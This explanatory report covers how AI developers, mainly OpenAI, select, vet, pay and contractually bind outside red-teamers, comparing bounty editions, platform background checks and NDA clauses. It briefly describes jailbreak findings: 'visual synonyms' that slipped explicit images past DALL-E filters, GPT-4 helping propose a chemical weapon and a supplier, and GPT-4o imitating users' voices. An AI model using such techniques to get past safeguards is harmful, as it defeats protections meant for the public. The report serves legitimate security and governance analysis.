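# How AI developers select, pay and bind freelance red-teamers

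## Who outside red-teamers are and why developers hire them

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with its maker's consent, to find its faults before other people do. When the system is an AI model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, this mostly means writing requests and varying them until the model does something it should not. In a submission to the US standards agency NIST, OpenAI defined the term broadly to include harmful capabilities and threats to infrastructure as well as harmful outputs. Developers do much of this work with their own staff and some with other AI models. They also bring in external red-teamers, people outside their staff who try to make a model fail or misbehave so that the developer can fix the fault.

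One example comes from GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024 and that can hold a spoken conversation. OpenAI meant it to answer in preset voices, but *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that testers found it would sometimes imitate the voice of the person talking to it. This behavior is odd but harmless in a test, but a fraudster could use it. OpenAI used the testers' data to build safeguards (measures that stop harmful outputs, such as trained refusals, filters and account bans) and an automated check that detects when the model uses a voice other than the one assigned to it.

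Ahmad and colleagues call a red-teaming effort scoped to a particular model or risk area a campaign. The developer's staff decide which risks matter and who should test for them, choose which version of the model to test, and give testers an interface and instructions. Testers usually report each finding in a set format, giving the prompt, the model's response, the type of harm, and a severity rating with reasons. Staff then decide whether the behaviour breaks an existing policy or calls for a new one. Staff also turn good prompts into automated tests that they can easily rerun on later models. OpenAI (2025) converted thousands of testers' conversations into such tests for the image generator in GPT-4o. A summary of the campaign normally appears in the system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its testing, risks and safeguards.

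### What outsiders add

Only a specialist can judge some of a model's answers. Andrew White, a professor of chemical engineering, used GPT-4 before its release to propose a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. He then used it, with added tools for searching papers and suppliers, to find somewhere to have the compound made. Murgia (2023), who interviewed more than a dozen of the GPT-4 testers, reports the case in *OpenAI's red team*. Anyone on the company's staff could have typed White's request, but only a chemist could tell whether the reply was dangerous or nonsense. Ahmad and colleagues expect the expertise required to rise, since fewer people are qualified to assess a more capable model's answers.

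Developers also hire outsiders for their languages and regional knowledge. Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher, tested GPT-4 in English and Farsi and found that it invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, got prejudiced answers when he asked about particular groups. According to Murgia, Gollo was the only African tester, which suggests that the group hired fell short of this aim. OpenAI acknowledged in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that its testers typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that the choice of testers probably influenced how they probed the model and interpreted its risks.

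Outsiders also think of attacks that the developer has not. Testers of OpenAI's DALL-E image generators found that they could get sexually explicit pictures past the filters with "visual synonyms", words for innocent things that look like the forbidden ones. This is a simple jailbreak, a prompt or method that gets a model past its safeguards. It is less clear how long a tester keeps bringing new ideas. OpenAI (2023) promised to emphasise new perspectives from one campaign to the next, but in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) it praises testers who return launch after launch, because they already know its safeguards and build on their earlier attacks. Both approaches can be right, but a developer that favours returning testers will end up with a small group of people who know a great deal about its defences.

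The last reason is independence. Ahmad and colleagues argue that outside experts make the results more trustworthy by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest. This seems the weakest of the four reasons, because the developer picks the testers, usually pays them, controls which version they see and decides what to publish. Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models*, based on interviews with four people who had tested OpenAI's models, reports that some testers decline payment. One interviewee, Nathan Labenz, expected a truly independent body to take over the work eventually. An outside red-teamer can offer a useful judgement free of the company's habits of thought, but can't make the company act on it.

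### The ways of engaging an individual

The closest thing to a regular job for an outside red-teamer is membership in a standing network. OpenAI has a network of experts it can call on when a project suits their field. It pays members for the projects they join but doesn't guarantee them work, and a member may work as little as five hours in a year. Members also sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal specified information.

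Bounty hunters earn by results instead of hours, so they can spend weeks on failed attempts and earn nothing. An invite-only bounty pays prizes for specified findings and admits only people the developer has approved after checks on matters such as track record, identity, conflicts of interest or criminal record. The usual target is a universal jailbreak, one prompt or method that gets a model past its safeguards across a whole set of forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for one through HackerOne, a company that runs such schemes. Developers also run bounties for the general public, such as the safety programme that OpenAI (2026) opened in March 2026. Outside companies stage contests too. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported one with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking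 leading developers' models. People who test without an invitation depend more on a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules.

A subject-matter expert may not attack the model at all. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of experts who tested their own biological scenarios on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, then scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. They used a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer every request, including harmful ones, so they had no refusals to defeat. For that reason, OpenAI treats this work as separate from red teaming, and on a strict definition these experts are not red-teamers. This report includes them because their access is, if anything, more dangerous than a red-teamer's.

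Staffing firms supply freelancers too. A July 2026 Mercor listing, *AI Safety Red Teamer*, offered $70 to $84 an hour to people with a degree and five years' experience in a field such as cybersecurity, life sciences or investigative journalism. Mercor named no client. The testers would be independent contractors, working remotely and on their own schedule from the United States or nearly 40 European countries. Similar jobs on the platform can have a different legal arrangement. For Mercor's *LLM Red Team Specialist*, a separate staffing company employs the tester, runs the payroll and benefits, and places the person in the client's team. OpenAI drew the testers of GPT-4o's image generator partly from its own network and partly from Scale AI, a contractor that supplies human labour for AI development.

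Finally, some people get early access for their own research. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply by 10 January 2025 to study its next models, either by building evaluations or by demonstrating, under controlled conditions, how a model could cause serious harm. OpenAI mentioned no pay and said the scheme did not replace its red teaming. Like paid testers, these researchers see unreleased models, but they have less of a working relationship to lose.

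All these people differ from the staff of evaluator organisations, which are firms, institutes or non-profits that test models under their own contracts with developers. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have each published assessments of OpenAI models under such contracts. The organisation negotiates the terms and is responsible for its employees' conduct. OpenAI requires its suppliers to verify their workers' identities, screen their backgrounds where the law permits, train them in security every year and bind them to confidentiality. Outsiders cannot always tell the two groups apart, because OpenAI has credited individuals and firms together. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI attributed the outside jailbreak testing to four private organisations and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Some people who would once have signed up alone may now do the same work inside such firms, but no published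 figures show whether this is the case.

### From one-off groups to a continuing programme

OpenAI began using outside testers for its major releases in 2022. That February it invited 23 researchers to look for flaws in DALL-E 2 before release. In August it began recruiting for GPT-4, and it eventually engaged more than 50 experts. According to Murgia, each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months. OpenAI assembled each group for a single product. In September 2023 it opened applications for its standing network, aiming to replace these one-off engagements with testers it already knew.

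Developers then began to offer prizes. Anthropic announced an invite-only jailbreak bounty in August 2024, giving participants access to a safeguard system that it had not yet deployed. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) followed on 17 July 2025 and offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to clear ten questions on biology and chemistry. OpenAI repeated the exercise in September with its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) and in April 2026 with its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). On 9 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) converted the series into a continuing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Past applicants did not have to reapply, and the scope will move from model to model. Testers who stay on will therefore learn about several generations of safeguards, rather than just one as GPT-4 testers did.

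### What a tester can expose

The most obvious secret is the model itself, including what it can do, roughly when it will come out and the fact that it exists. One GPT-4o tester told Sherwood News that they tried five or six versions over three months. Each was a snapshot, a saved version of a model at one point in its development, which may never be released. Most of this information stops being secret at launch, and some testers never have any of it, such as those in OpenAI's first biology bounty, who were attacking a product already on sale.

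The risk of publishing a model's outputs varies. An early model's racist joke embarrasses its developer, and a journalist might reasonably want to print it. White's nerve agent is an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could enable harm, and it remains one after the model launches. Working jailbreaks fall somewhere in between. Ahmad and colleagues warn that exposing a method not yet widely known can speed up misuse, and a universal jailbreak is the worst case because it gets the model to answer every question in the set. The developer can patch it so that the exact prompt stops working, but the idea behind it may still work. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute reported in GPT-5.6, yet the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

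Testers also receive instructions, which can describe the model's known weaknesses, its existing safeguards and the risks that most worry the company. Labenz posted some of OpenAI's instructions for GPT-4 on X. The passage that Sherwood News quotes only encouraged testers to explore new uses, but a document listing the safeguards would help an attacker. The extra visibility that OpenAI gave the organisations testing GPT-5.6 would also help an attacker, because they could read the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations and see in real time how its filters had labelled each message.

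Testers can also share their login credentials, which discloses no particular fact but lets strangers use the model. This happened in November 2024, when artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, opened it to the public. The developer can at least cut off this access, so offboarding (ending a tester's participation and access) is a security measure as well as an administrative one.

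An employee usually works for one company, on its equipment, under a manager who would notice a change in behaviour, whereas the freelancer in Mercor's listing works from home and chooses their own hours. Entrants to OpenAI's biology bounties must already have ChatGPT accounts. Members of OpenAI's network remain free to publish and to take other work, even though its criteria include having no conflicts of interest. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers with research or business interests can benefit from early access without disclosing anything. A freelancer's clients may also be rivals. *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a finding by WIRED magazine that hundreds of contractors on a Meta project had posed as teenagers to test ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. A freelancer who took that job and also tested for one of those chatbots' developers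 would owe confidentiality to both companies.

Even when testers work remotely, the developer can usually record what they type because it normally hosts the model, though OpenAI has agreed not to do this with some evaluator organisations. The developer cannot see a phone pointed at the screen. Ordinary rules are also hard to enforce on a large outside workforce. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several of OpenAI's thousands of contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do their work. They were training models, not attacking them, and they were caught. The case shows that people may break a rule they have signed, but it provides little evidence of how often red-teamers break confidentiality.

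### The available evidence

Programme pages show what a developer asked for and offered when recruiting, but not whom it turned away. System cards describe what testers did, in the developer's words. Bounty results give prices and successes, and statutes limit what any contract can forbid. Interviews describe how the work is done, but only from people willing to talk; two of the testers who spoke to Sherwood News did so anonymously because of their NDAs. Reports of leaks cover only the leaks that somebody noticed. The main gap is the contracts, since signed agreements with individuals are rarely public. Confidentiality clauses may be one reason. Excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025, from its agreements with third parties that assess models before release, class the terms of the agreement as confidential information. It is not publicly known whether network members or bounty hunters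 sign the same terms.

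## What programme pages say about selection and screening

A developer that wants strangers to apply has to tell them whom it is looking for, so its calls for applicants, its forms and the rules of the platforms it uses are useful evidence about selection. They show what applicants had to submit, such as a 150-word plan, but can leave out checks the developer makes itself. For example, a developer may look into criminal records without asking about them on the form, and it has some reason not to disclose this, because people who know about the checks can prepare for them. OpenAI has published enough calls since 2023 to compare one with the next. Those calls don't show how Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or xAI select people, since each company makes its own decisions about whom to admit.

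### OpenAI's Red Teaming Network

OpenAI published seven criteria when it opened applications for its Red Teaming Network in September 2023. It wanted people with demonstrated expertise in a relevant field, a passion for AI safety and no conflicts of interest. It also wanted diverse backgrounds, a wide range of countries and fluency in more than one language. It marked the last criterion, technical ability, as "not required", and experience with AI was also optional. It listed 26 fields, including chemistry, cybersecurity, anthropology, child safety and steganography (hiding messages inside innocent-looking ones).

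Several of these criteria, such as geographic diversity, describe a group rather than one person. OpenAI presumably compared each candidate with the people it had already accepted, so an economist in Nairobi might have got in ahead of a better-known one in California. It had reason to do this because its GPT-4 testers had been a narrow mix. The call is evidence that OpenAI wanted a more varied group, but it does not show who eventually joined.

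The only rule that concerns trust is the one against conflicts of interest, which OpenAI did not define. A chemist who consults for a drug company might have a conflict, and so might a researcher who used to work for another AI developer. Members could take other work, so a second job alone cannot have disqualified them. The call contains nothing about how staff would discover a conflict, or about identity documents, criminal records or references. OpenAI may have asked about these things later, when a member was about to join a project and sign an NDA.

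OpenAI placed the people it admitted on what it called its "bench" of experts, then chose among them for each project according to fit. Such occasional work, as little as five hours in a year, suits busy academics but complicates screening. A background check can take far longer than the work itself, and a declaration made in 2023 is out of date once the member has joined a rival company. OpenAI could ask again each time it chooses people for a project, although it did not promise to.

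Applications closed on 1 December 2023. For a time OpenAI said on the page that it might reopen them "in the near future", but by November 2026 it had removed that line and applications were still closed. The network still supplied some of the testers for GPT-4o's image generator in 2025. OpenAI also continued to use outside testers more generally, and in September 2026 it cited external and internal jailbreak testing as evidence that GPT-6 Astra was harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6.

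No later scheme is a direct replacement. OpenAI's early-access scheme was for researchers with their own projects. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Fellowship for outside researchers, engineers and practitioners, to run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. According to Dawan Africa's *OpenAI announces Safety Fellowship to advance AI alignment and robustness*, fellows receive a monthly stipend and computing resources but no access to OpenAI's systems, and they work mainly with open-source models and public interfaces. Applicants for this less sensitive role needed a letter of reference, which OpenAI did not request in its network call or bounty announcements. OpenAI probably wanted referees to vouch for applicants' ability to do research over several months, so the requirement is poor evidence of a security check.

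### Four editions of the biology bounty

OpenAI's biology bounty now comes closest to open entry for outsiders who want to look for jailbreaks. OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from its public safety bounty and directed people to its private campaigns instead. The biology bounty has had four editions, and the terms of entry have changed with each.

| | July 2025 | August 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
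|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model in scope | ChatGPT Agent | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5, in the Codex Desktop coding app only | GPT-5.6 and later models; GPT-5.5 until 27 July |
| Applications | 17 to 29 July | 25 August to 15 September | 23 April to 22 June | Rolling, with no closing date |
| Start of testing | 29 July | 16 September | No date on the application portal | Continuing programme |
| Challenge | Ten questions on biology and chemistry | Ten questions on biology and chemistry | Five questions on biology | A "predefined biosafety challenge" |
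| Applicants provide | Name, affiliation, brief track record, 150-word plan | The same | No list on the application portal | Name, country, affiliation, experience |
| Ways in | Vetted list and new applications | The same | The same | Applications; earlier applicants need not reapply |
| Top prize | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 |

For the first three editions, OpenAI both invited "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" and reviewed applications from people it did not know. It did not explain who had vetted the list, by what standard, or how a person might get onto it. The list probably included members of the network and past contractors. The July 2026 announcement does not mention the list, but OpenAI may still be inviting people. By then it had a year's worth of participants and applicants to draw on, and may have seen no need to mention them.

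The most important change for newcomers is that OpenAI no longer asks for a plan. In 2025 an applicant with no reputation could use the 150-word plan to show that they had a promising idea, though they had to describe their approach to OpenAI before knowing whether they would get in. By July 2026 OpenAI listed only name, affiliation and experience. Without a plan to judge, its reviewers must rely more on who the applicant is, which seems likely to favour people with a recognised employer or a record in the field.

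Pakistan Today's *Pakistani AI Researchers* (2026) reported that applicants also choose their country from a list that includes Pakistan. Earlier forms may have included this question too, since OpenAI's announcements only summarise its forms. The question's purpose is also uncertain; sanctions and payment rules are the most likely reasons, though it could also help staff recruit more widely. Applicants pick the answer themselves, so it doesn't prove where they are.

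OpenAI requires entrants to have a ChatGPT account already, and in 2025 it extended this rule to applicants' collaborators. The rule may be purely practical, since testers need some way to reach the model, but it could also work as light screening. OpenAI holds an email address and a history of use for every account, and a reviewer could check these records for earlier bans or suspicious requests. OpenAI has not said that anyone does so. An account is also weak evidence of identity, because almost anybody can open one under any name.

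OpenAI has also given people far longer to apply. The first window lasted 12 days, the second 21 and the third 60, and the fourth has no end date. For the second edition, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) gives 25 August as the opening date, but the announcement on the company's main site is dated 5 September, so a person who first heard of the bounty from that announcement had ten days left to apply. In April 2026 OpenAI began keeping unsuccessful applications for later cohorts, and in July it carried them over to the continuing programme. This gives it a pool of known candidates to choose from repeatedly, much as the network did, except that new people can still join. Candidates in the pool are not guaranteed a place.

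The task changed along with the form. From August 2025 the winning prompt had to work without triggering moderation, so it had to get past OpenAI's checks on the conversation as well as the model's own refusals. In 2025 OpenAI offered a second prize of $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten questions with several prompts, but it had dropped that prize by April 2026. The July 2026 announcement, unlike the earlier ones, did not reserve the top reward for the first person to succeed. OpenAI did not explain why it had raised the sum. The increase could reflect stronger safeguards, a shortage of good entrants or the value of the findings.

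Public pages can also be out of date about the private programmes they describe. In late October 2026 the bounty page still listed GPT-5.6, although OpenAI had published a safety overview of GPT-6 Astra the month before. OpenAI had promised to tell its researchers about changes in scope, so participants may know of targets that applicants do not.

SecurityWeek reported that the public safety bounty runs on Bugcrowd, a company that hosts bounties for other firms and publishes its rules on identity. OpenAI calls the biology bounty's platform only its "bio bug bounty platform" and does not name an operator, so entrants may go through Bugcrowd's checks, another company's or none.

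### The checks that bounty platforms publish

Companies that connect hackers with paying customers have dealt with the problem of trust for much longer than AI developers have, and their more detailed rules show what fuller screening could involve. However, the customer usually decides how much screening testers go through. HackerOne told the US Senate in written answers from around 2018 that screening for a restricted programme might cover identity, tax number, home address and criminal record, depending on the customer's preference. Anthropic's use of HackerOne to run its bounty therefore doesn't show how thoroughly anyone screened its testers.

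The most common check is of identity. At HackerOne, the hacker photographs an identity document and then their own face in real time, and a contractor called Veriff compares the two. The standard version is available to anyone who has submitted one valid report. Bugcrowd goes further and now requires a document and a live photograph from everyone who reports to the bounties it manages, public or private, except for an on-demand type. Bugcrowd's *Verifying Your Identity* attributes the requirement to large numbers of poor reports from new or rotating accounts. The requirement also improves security, because Bugcrowd blocks any document already linked to another account, including a banned one, so a person it has expelled cannot easily return under a new username.

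Checks on criminal records reach far fewer people. According to HackerOne's *Background Checks*, a hacker must first be an adult with a verified identity, accept stricter rules of conduct and have earned at least $15,000 in bounties. They also need a score of 4 for "signal" and 15 for "impact", which roughly measure how often their past reports were valid and how serious the flaws were. A company called Checkr then searches the last seven years of records, as far as local law allows, and repeats the check regularly. The check takes four or five days on average in the United States and up to 16 in the Netherlands. People from 15 countries and territories, including Israel, Hong Kong and Iran, cannot take part because HackerOne lists such checks as illegal there. A developer that wanted testers from everywhere, as OpenAI did for its network, would lose some of them if it required this check.

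Under HackerOne's *Clear Rules of Engagement*, which govern its vetted tier, hackers agree that the company may search for convictions and obtain court records, sanctions checks, professional references and reports on their character and reputation. HackerOne may repeat these checks for as long as a hacker remains in the tier, but the rules do not require it to run all of them. The rules name Berbix and First Advantage as contractors, while HackerOne's help pages name Veriff and Checkr, so at least one of the documents is out of date. HackerOne can also verify citizenship and the right to live in a country for customers with legal restrictions on who may work for them.

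Bugcrowd runs background checks only on a highly trusted group that it invites. *Getting to Know the Crowd*, Bugcrowd's answers to customers' questions about trust, still describes identity verification as optional, which suggests that the company made it compulsory only recently. It also describes heavier screening for sensitive work. Applicants to Bugcrowd's pool of penetration testers, who are paid to break into customers' systems, need references and an interview, and those accepted serve a probationary period. For teams that simulate a full attack on a company, Bugcrowd also checks candidates' employment histories and tests them with technical interviews and simulated operations. It checks researchers against American, European, Canadian and British sanctions lists before paying them.

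Synack does most of its screening before giving anyone access to a target. According to Synack, staff review the applicant's résumé, place them on a waiting list until customers need their skills or region, and test them with a private hacking exercise. The applicant then has an interview, where they must make certain declarations, followed by a background and identity check and training. Applicants with recognised certificates can skip some of the early stages but not the background check. Synack's *Building Trust with a Vetted Team of Security Researchers* puts the historical acceptance rate below 10%. That rate reflects skill and demand as well as trustworthiness, so it does not show what share of applicants Synack considered safe.

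Synack also has the clearest rule on conflicts of interest, which bars employees and contractors of other bounty companies. Applicants can easily understand the rule, and recruiters can check it against a résumé. An AI developer could copy it by barring anyone who works for another AI developer, but it would lose candidates who are hard to replace. Few people know both how to jailbreak a model and which biological answers are dangerous, and several developers want them. Synack also excludes residents of countries under US sanctions or trade restrictions, and its examples include China and Russia. For work on government systems, it has limited applicants to citizens of the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand.

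Freelancers who come through a staffing firm may face more checks than those who apply to a developer directly. OpenAI's supplier rules call for identity and background checks on workers, but its announcements for the network and the biology bounty contain no equivalent requirement. A direct applicant could therefore do similar work to a supplier's worker after completing a form and signing an NDA, without a documented background check. The Mercor listings specify the skills required, and a client's supplier rules may add identity and background checks.

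### A biologist applies

A microbiologist at a public university who has published on dangerous pathogens but never reported a software flaw would have suited OpenAI's network well in 2023, and in 2026 she can apply to the biology bounty. For the 2025 editions, OpenAI invited people with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical or biological risk, so her field could have been enough. Pakistan Today described a similar mix of backgrounds for the current programme. The application asks for her name, country, affiliation and experience. If OpenAI selects her, she signs an NDA before she gets access to the testing platform.

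OpenAI's programme pages do not describe what happens between the application form and the decision. A sensible reviewer would look up an academic applicant's papers, find her page on the university's website and write to the address there. Staff might also search for her name on sanctions lists, look at how she has used ChatGPT or ask whether she advises another AI company. These checks are plausible and would take little effort, but the pages mention none of them.

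An expert from outside software security could not reach most of the platforms' stricter checks. HackerOne would not verify her identity until she had submitted a valid report, or offer her a criminal-record check until she had earned $15,000 from bounties. Bugcrowd would accept her identity document, but *Viewing and Accepting Invitations* explains that the company's software chooses people for private work by their skills, their reports over the past 90 days and their performance over time, and she has no reports. Her application to Synack would probably end at its hacking exercise. These companies base trust on a record of finding software flaws, so she would start with none even if she were good at judging whether a model's answer is dangerous.

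A developer can still recruit a biologist who doesn't meet the platforms' standard thresholds. Bugcrowd lets customers invite people to a private programme directly by email and set their own requirements for identity and background. A developer could also send her through a staffing firm, or pay a screening company itself. The obstacle is therefore the standard thresholds, since the checks would work as well on a biologist as on a hacker.

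How much each check would help depends on the risk the developer is worried about. The table covers three: that the applicant is impersonating the microbiologist, that the microbiologist also works for a competitor, and that she plans to sell her access.

| Check | Documented use | False identity | Competing employer | Resale of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name, affiliation and experience on a form | OpenAI's biology bounty | Stops only a careless impostor | Reveals a job that she admits to | No help |
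| Existing ChatGPT account | OpenAI's biology bounty | Weak evidence | No help | Might help staff trace it afterwards |
| Search for papers and a staff page | None; plausible | Confirms that the scientist exists | May reveal a public second job | No help |
| Identity document, usually with a live photograph | Bugcrowd, HackerOne; Synack checks identity by an unspecified method | Stops most impostors | No help | Deters, because the seller has a known name |
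| Criminal-record check | HackerOne for selected hackers; background checks at Bugcrowd and Synack | Some help | No help | Finds only people with a relevant record |
| References or employment history | Bugcrowd for sensitive work; permitted at HackerOne | Some help | Good chance of finding a declared job | Little help |
| Ban on conflicting work | Synack; undefined in OpenAI's network | No help | Stops honest applicants and gives grounds to remove others | No help |
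| Logging of test traffic | Synack | No help | No help | May reveal a stranger at work |

A busy reviewer is most likely to rely on a search for the applicant's papers. But an impostor would pose as a real scientist with a good record, so strong publications would make the fraud more convincing. Writing to the scientist at her university address would expose most impostors. Requiring an identity document with a live photograph would too, without relying on the reviewer to find the right address, although a good forgery could still get through.

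A competing employer is harder to find because the applicant may not have lied. Suppose the microbiologist truthfully gives her university as her affiliation, but also spends a few days a month scoring biology answers for another AI developer. Her passport is genuine and she has no criminal record. An employment check might confirm the university post and miss the consultancy, especially if an NDA prevents her from naming the client. The developer's best tool is a direct, clearly defined question, such as whether she has accepted paid work from any other AI developer in the past year. She could at least answer that yes or no without naming the client.

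Screening is weakest against testers who resell their access, since they can join under their real identities and may decide to sell only later. Detecting resale depends on monitoring how people use their access. Synack routes its testers' traffic through its own network, records it and can halt a test at once. OpenAI could look for similar signs on its own systems, such as one account in use from two countries or a sudden change in the kind of question asked. The biology bounties have mostly concerned models already on sale, so a buyer would gain little from a tester's login except the challenge questions, and would pay more for a working jailbreak. Resale matters more with an unreleased or helpful-only model, because access to the model would itself be worth buying.

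## What the published contract wording forbids and allows

OpenAI's outside testers usually sign an NDA before they start. In its 2023 call for network members, OpenAI warned that projects often come with an NDA or stay confidential "for an indefinite period". A member who signs on those terms has no date after which she can speak, though the restriction may not be permanent. OpenAI also told members that they could go on publishing their own research. It did not explain how to distinguish that research from project work, which could be hard for a linguist who already studies how chatbots answer in Farsi and then tests the same thing for OpenAI. The company added that it had published many of its testers' findings in system cards and blog posts. OpenAI chooses which findings to publish and writes the account itself.

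The statement to bounty hunters is shorter and covers more. In April 2026 OpenAI told applicants to its biology bounty that the NDA applies to all prompts, completions (the model's replies), findings and communications. That includes the entrant's own failed prompts. "Communications" presumably includes OpenAI's messages about whether a jailbreak has won, so an entrant who thinks the company wrongly refused a prize could not publish the exchange. OpenAI gave no end date here either. The secrecy applies even when the model is already on sale, as it has been in most of the biology bounties. A stranger who found the same jailbreak with an ordinary account would not have signed this NDA.

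### OpenAI's agreements with assessors

In November 2025, OpenAI published three passages from its agreements with third parties that assess models before release, calling them "illustrative excerpts". Most of these assessors are organisations, and OpenAI treats their work as separate from red teaming, so an individual red-teamer's contract may be stricter or looser.

The passages also appear to come from more than one agreement, so a tester can't assume that she would benefit from all three. Two call the outside party the "Supplier". The third uses "Researcher" and "Receiving Party", and it lists exceptions to "the foregoing", a duty that OpenAI did not publish. The passages are still the best public guide to how OpenAI's lawyers draft such terms.

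Under the supplier wording, confidential information includes anything about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research that the supplier learns while doing the job. OpenAI does not have to mark it as secret. A release date mentioned in an email or a description of a model's safeguards would qualify.

The supplier's work product is also confidential. OpenAI did not publish a definition of that term, but it presumably means whatever the supplier makes for the project, such as prompts, scores and reports. A tester would therefore have to keep her own writing confidential as soon as she produces it.

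The agreement's terms are also confidential. A supplier may not show the contract to another tester to compare pay or publication rights. She also may not tell readers of her report what conditions OpenAI imposed, unless OpenAI agrees. This is one of the harder clauses to defend, since OpenAI published some of the wording itself without apparent harm.

The supplier also must not use confidential information "in any way, commercially or otherwise", except to do the work for OpenAI. If a chemist writes a prompt during the project, that prompt is work product, and trying it on Google's model would be a forbidden use even if she told nobody. The clause would also forbid her from building a product on what she had learned. Read literally, it would forbid her from letting the results guide her next research project, although it is hard to see how OpenAI could detect that.

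Under the passage on publication, either the supplier keeps the right to use the work product for research, academic publication and education, or OpenAI owns the work and licenses that right back. The use must not be commercial and must not disclose confidential information without OpenAI's advance written permission. The supplier must also submit the text and get written approval before "any publication or disclosure", which seems to include conference talks. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published wording does not limit the review to those grounds or set a deadline for an answer, so OpenAI could block a paper by not replying.

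One passage in OpenAI's supplier wording makes all work product confidential, and the other lets the supplier publish work product only if doing so discloses nothing confidential. Together, they prevent the supplier from publishing any work product without OpenAI's approval, which OpenAI can give for a particular paper. The publication passage also specifies that work product from non-public models is confidential, which would be unnecessary if all work product already were. The two passages may come from different agreements, or the drafting may overlap.

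A non-public model is any model, version or snapshot that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the supplier's proposed publication date. The date matters because a supplier can write a paper while a model is secret and plan to publish it after launch. Including snapshots matters even more, because a tester may have worked on a version that differs from the one on sale.

The duty of confidentiality does not cover information that is already public through no fault of the supplier, that she can show she already knew, or that she lawfully received from somebody else without restrictions. A chemist who has taught a reaction for years can go on teaching it after a model describes it to her. The researcher wording also exempts information that the recipient's staff or advisers developed independently without access to OpenAI's secrets. A university could use this exception by showing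 that a separate laboratory did the work, but a freelancer has no such laboratory and would struggle to prove that a later idea did not draw on what she had seen.

The researcher wording is also the only one of the passages with a time limit. The duty ends separately for each piece of information, two years after its disclosure, except that the researcher must keep trade secrets confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is commercially valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The passage has no procedure for deciding what qualifies, so a researcher who thought her two years were up would have to judge for herself and risk a lawsuit if OpenAI disagreed.

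Before the two years are up, the researcher can publish only in non-commercial research or academic publications. The wording requires OpenAI's written approval unless the results come from a version that OpenAI has made generally available. This exception is the most generous term in the three passages.

Finally, the researcher may disclose what a law or court order requires, if she tries to limit the disclosure, seeks confidential treatment and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. This exception helps a researcher who receives a court order more than one who wants to approach a regulator on her own initiative, though statutes protect some voluntary disclosures regardless of the contract.

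### A chemist with a finding

Suppose OpenAI gives a chemist access to a model snapshot on 1 March 2026. That day she finds that the model will help plan the synthesis of a dangerous compound if the request looks like a school exercise. OpenAI abandons the snapshot and never releases it. She wants to publish a short academic paper that describes the failure but omits the prompt and the chemistry.

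Under the publication passage, she needs OpenAI's agreement to publish, no matter how long she waits. The snapshot will still be a non-public model on any date she proposes, so her result will remain confidential. She needs both advance written permission to disclose the result and written approval of the paper.

The supplier's general duty of confidence also bars her from disclosing her finding, because it is both work product and information about OpenAI's products. The printed wording gives no end date for this duty. If OpenAI described the failure in a system card, she could repeat that description, since it would be public through no fault of hers, but she could not add details of her own.

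The researcher wording gives her a better chance. She could publish with written approval, or wait until after 1 March 2028. The two years run from "disclosure", which doesn't quite fit something she discovered herself, but the natural starting point is the day she saw the model's reply. After the two years, she would have to decide whether the flaw was a trade secret. An abandoned model's bad answer has little obvious commercial value, but OpenAI could argue that the flaw reveals how it trains models, or that the same weakness exists in a current product. Two years is also a long time in this field. OpenAI ran four editions of its biology bounty, each on a newer model, in about half that time.

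Now suppose OpenAI releases exactly the version she tested on 1 April 2026. The model is no longer non-public, which removes that reason for secrecy under the publication passage, but she still needs written approval for the paper. The general duty of confidence is stricter, because releasing the model does not make her finding about it public, and the finding is still work product. Under the researcher wording, she could apparently publish on launch day without asking. There is a small doubt about results she obtained before the launch, but permission depends on which version produced them, and that version is now available to everyone.

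More often, the released version will differ from the one tested. One GPT-4o tester used five or six versions in three months, and at most one of those can have been the version released to the public. If OpenAI releases a later version on 1 April, the chemist's snapshot will still be unreleased and her original result will be no easier to publish.

| Wording | Snapshot never released | Tested version released on 1 April 2026 | Later version released on 1 April 2026 |
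|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's right to publish | Only with permission to disclose the result and approval of the paper | From 1 April, with approval of the paper | Original result: same as if never released |
| Supplier's duty of confidence | Only with OpenAI's agreement; no end date | The same | The same |
| Researcher's exceptions | With approval, or after 1 March 2028 if the flaw is not a trade secret | From 1 April, apparently without approval | Original result: same as if never released. New results from the public version: from 1 April |

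The tester could try to get round the problem by repeating the test on the public version with an ordinary account. The researcher wording seems to allow this, since the new result would come from a generally available model. It is risky under the supplier wording, because the prompt is work product from the project, and running it again for her own paper would be a use other than performing services for OpenAI. She might argue that any chemist could have thought of disguising the request as homework. That argument would be stronger if she could show that she had the idea before the project began, so keeping dated notes of what she already knew would help a tester who hopes to publish.

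### Anthropic's rules and the bounty platforms

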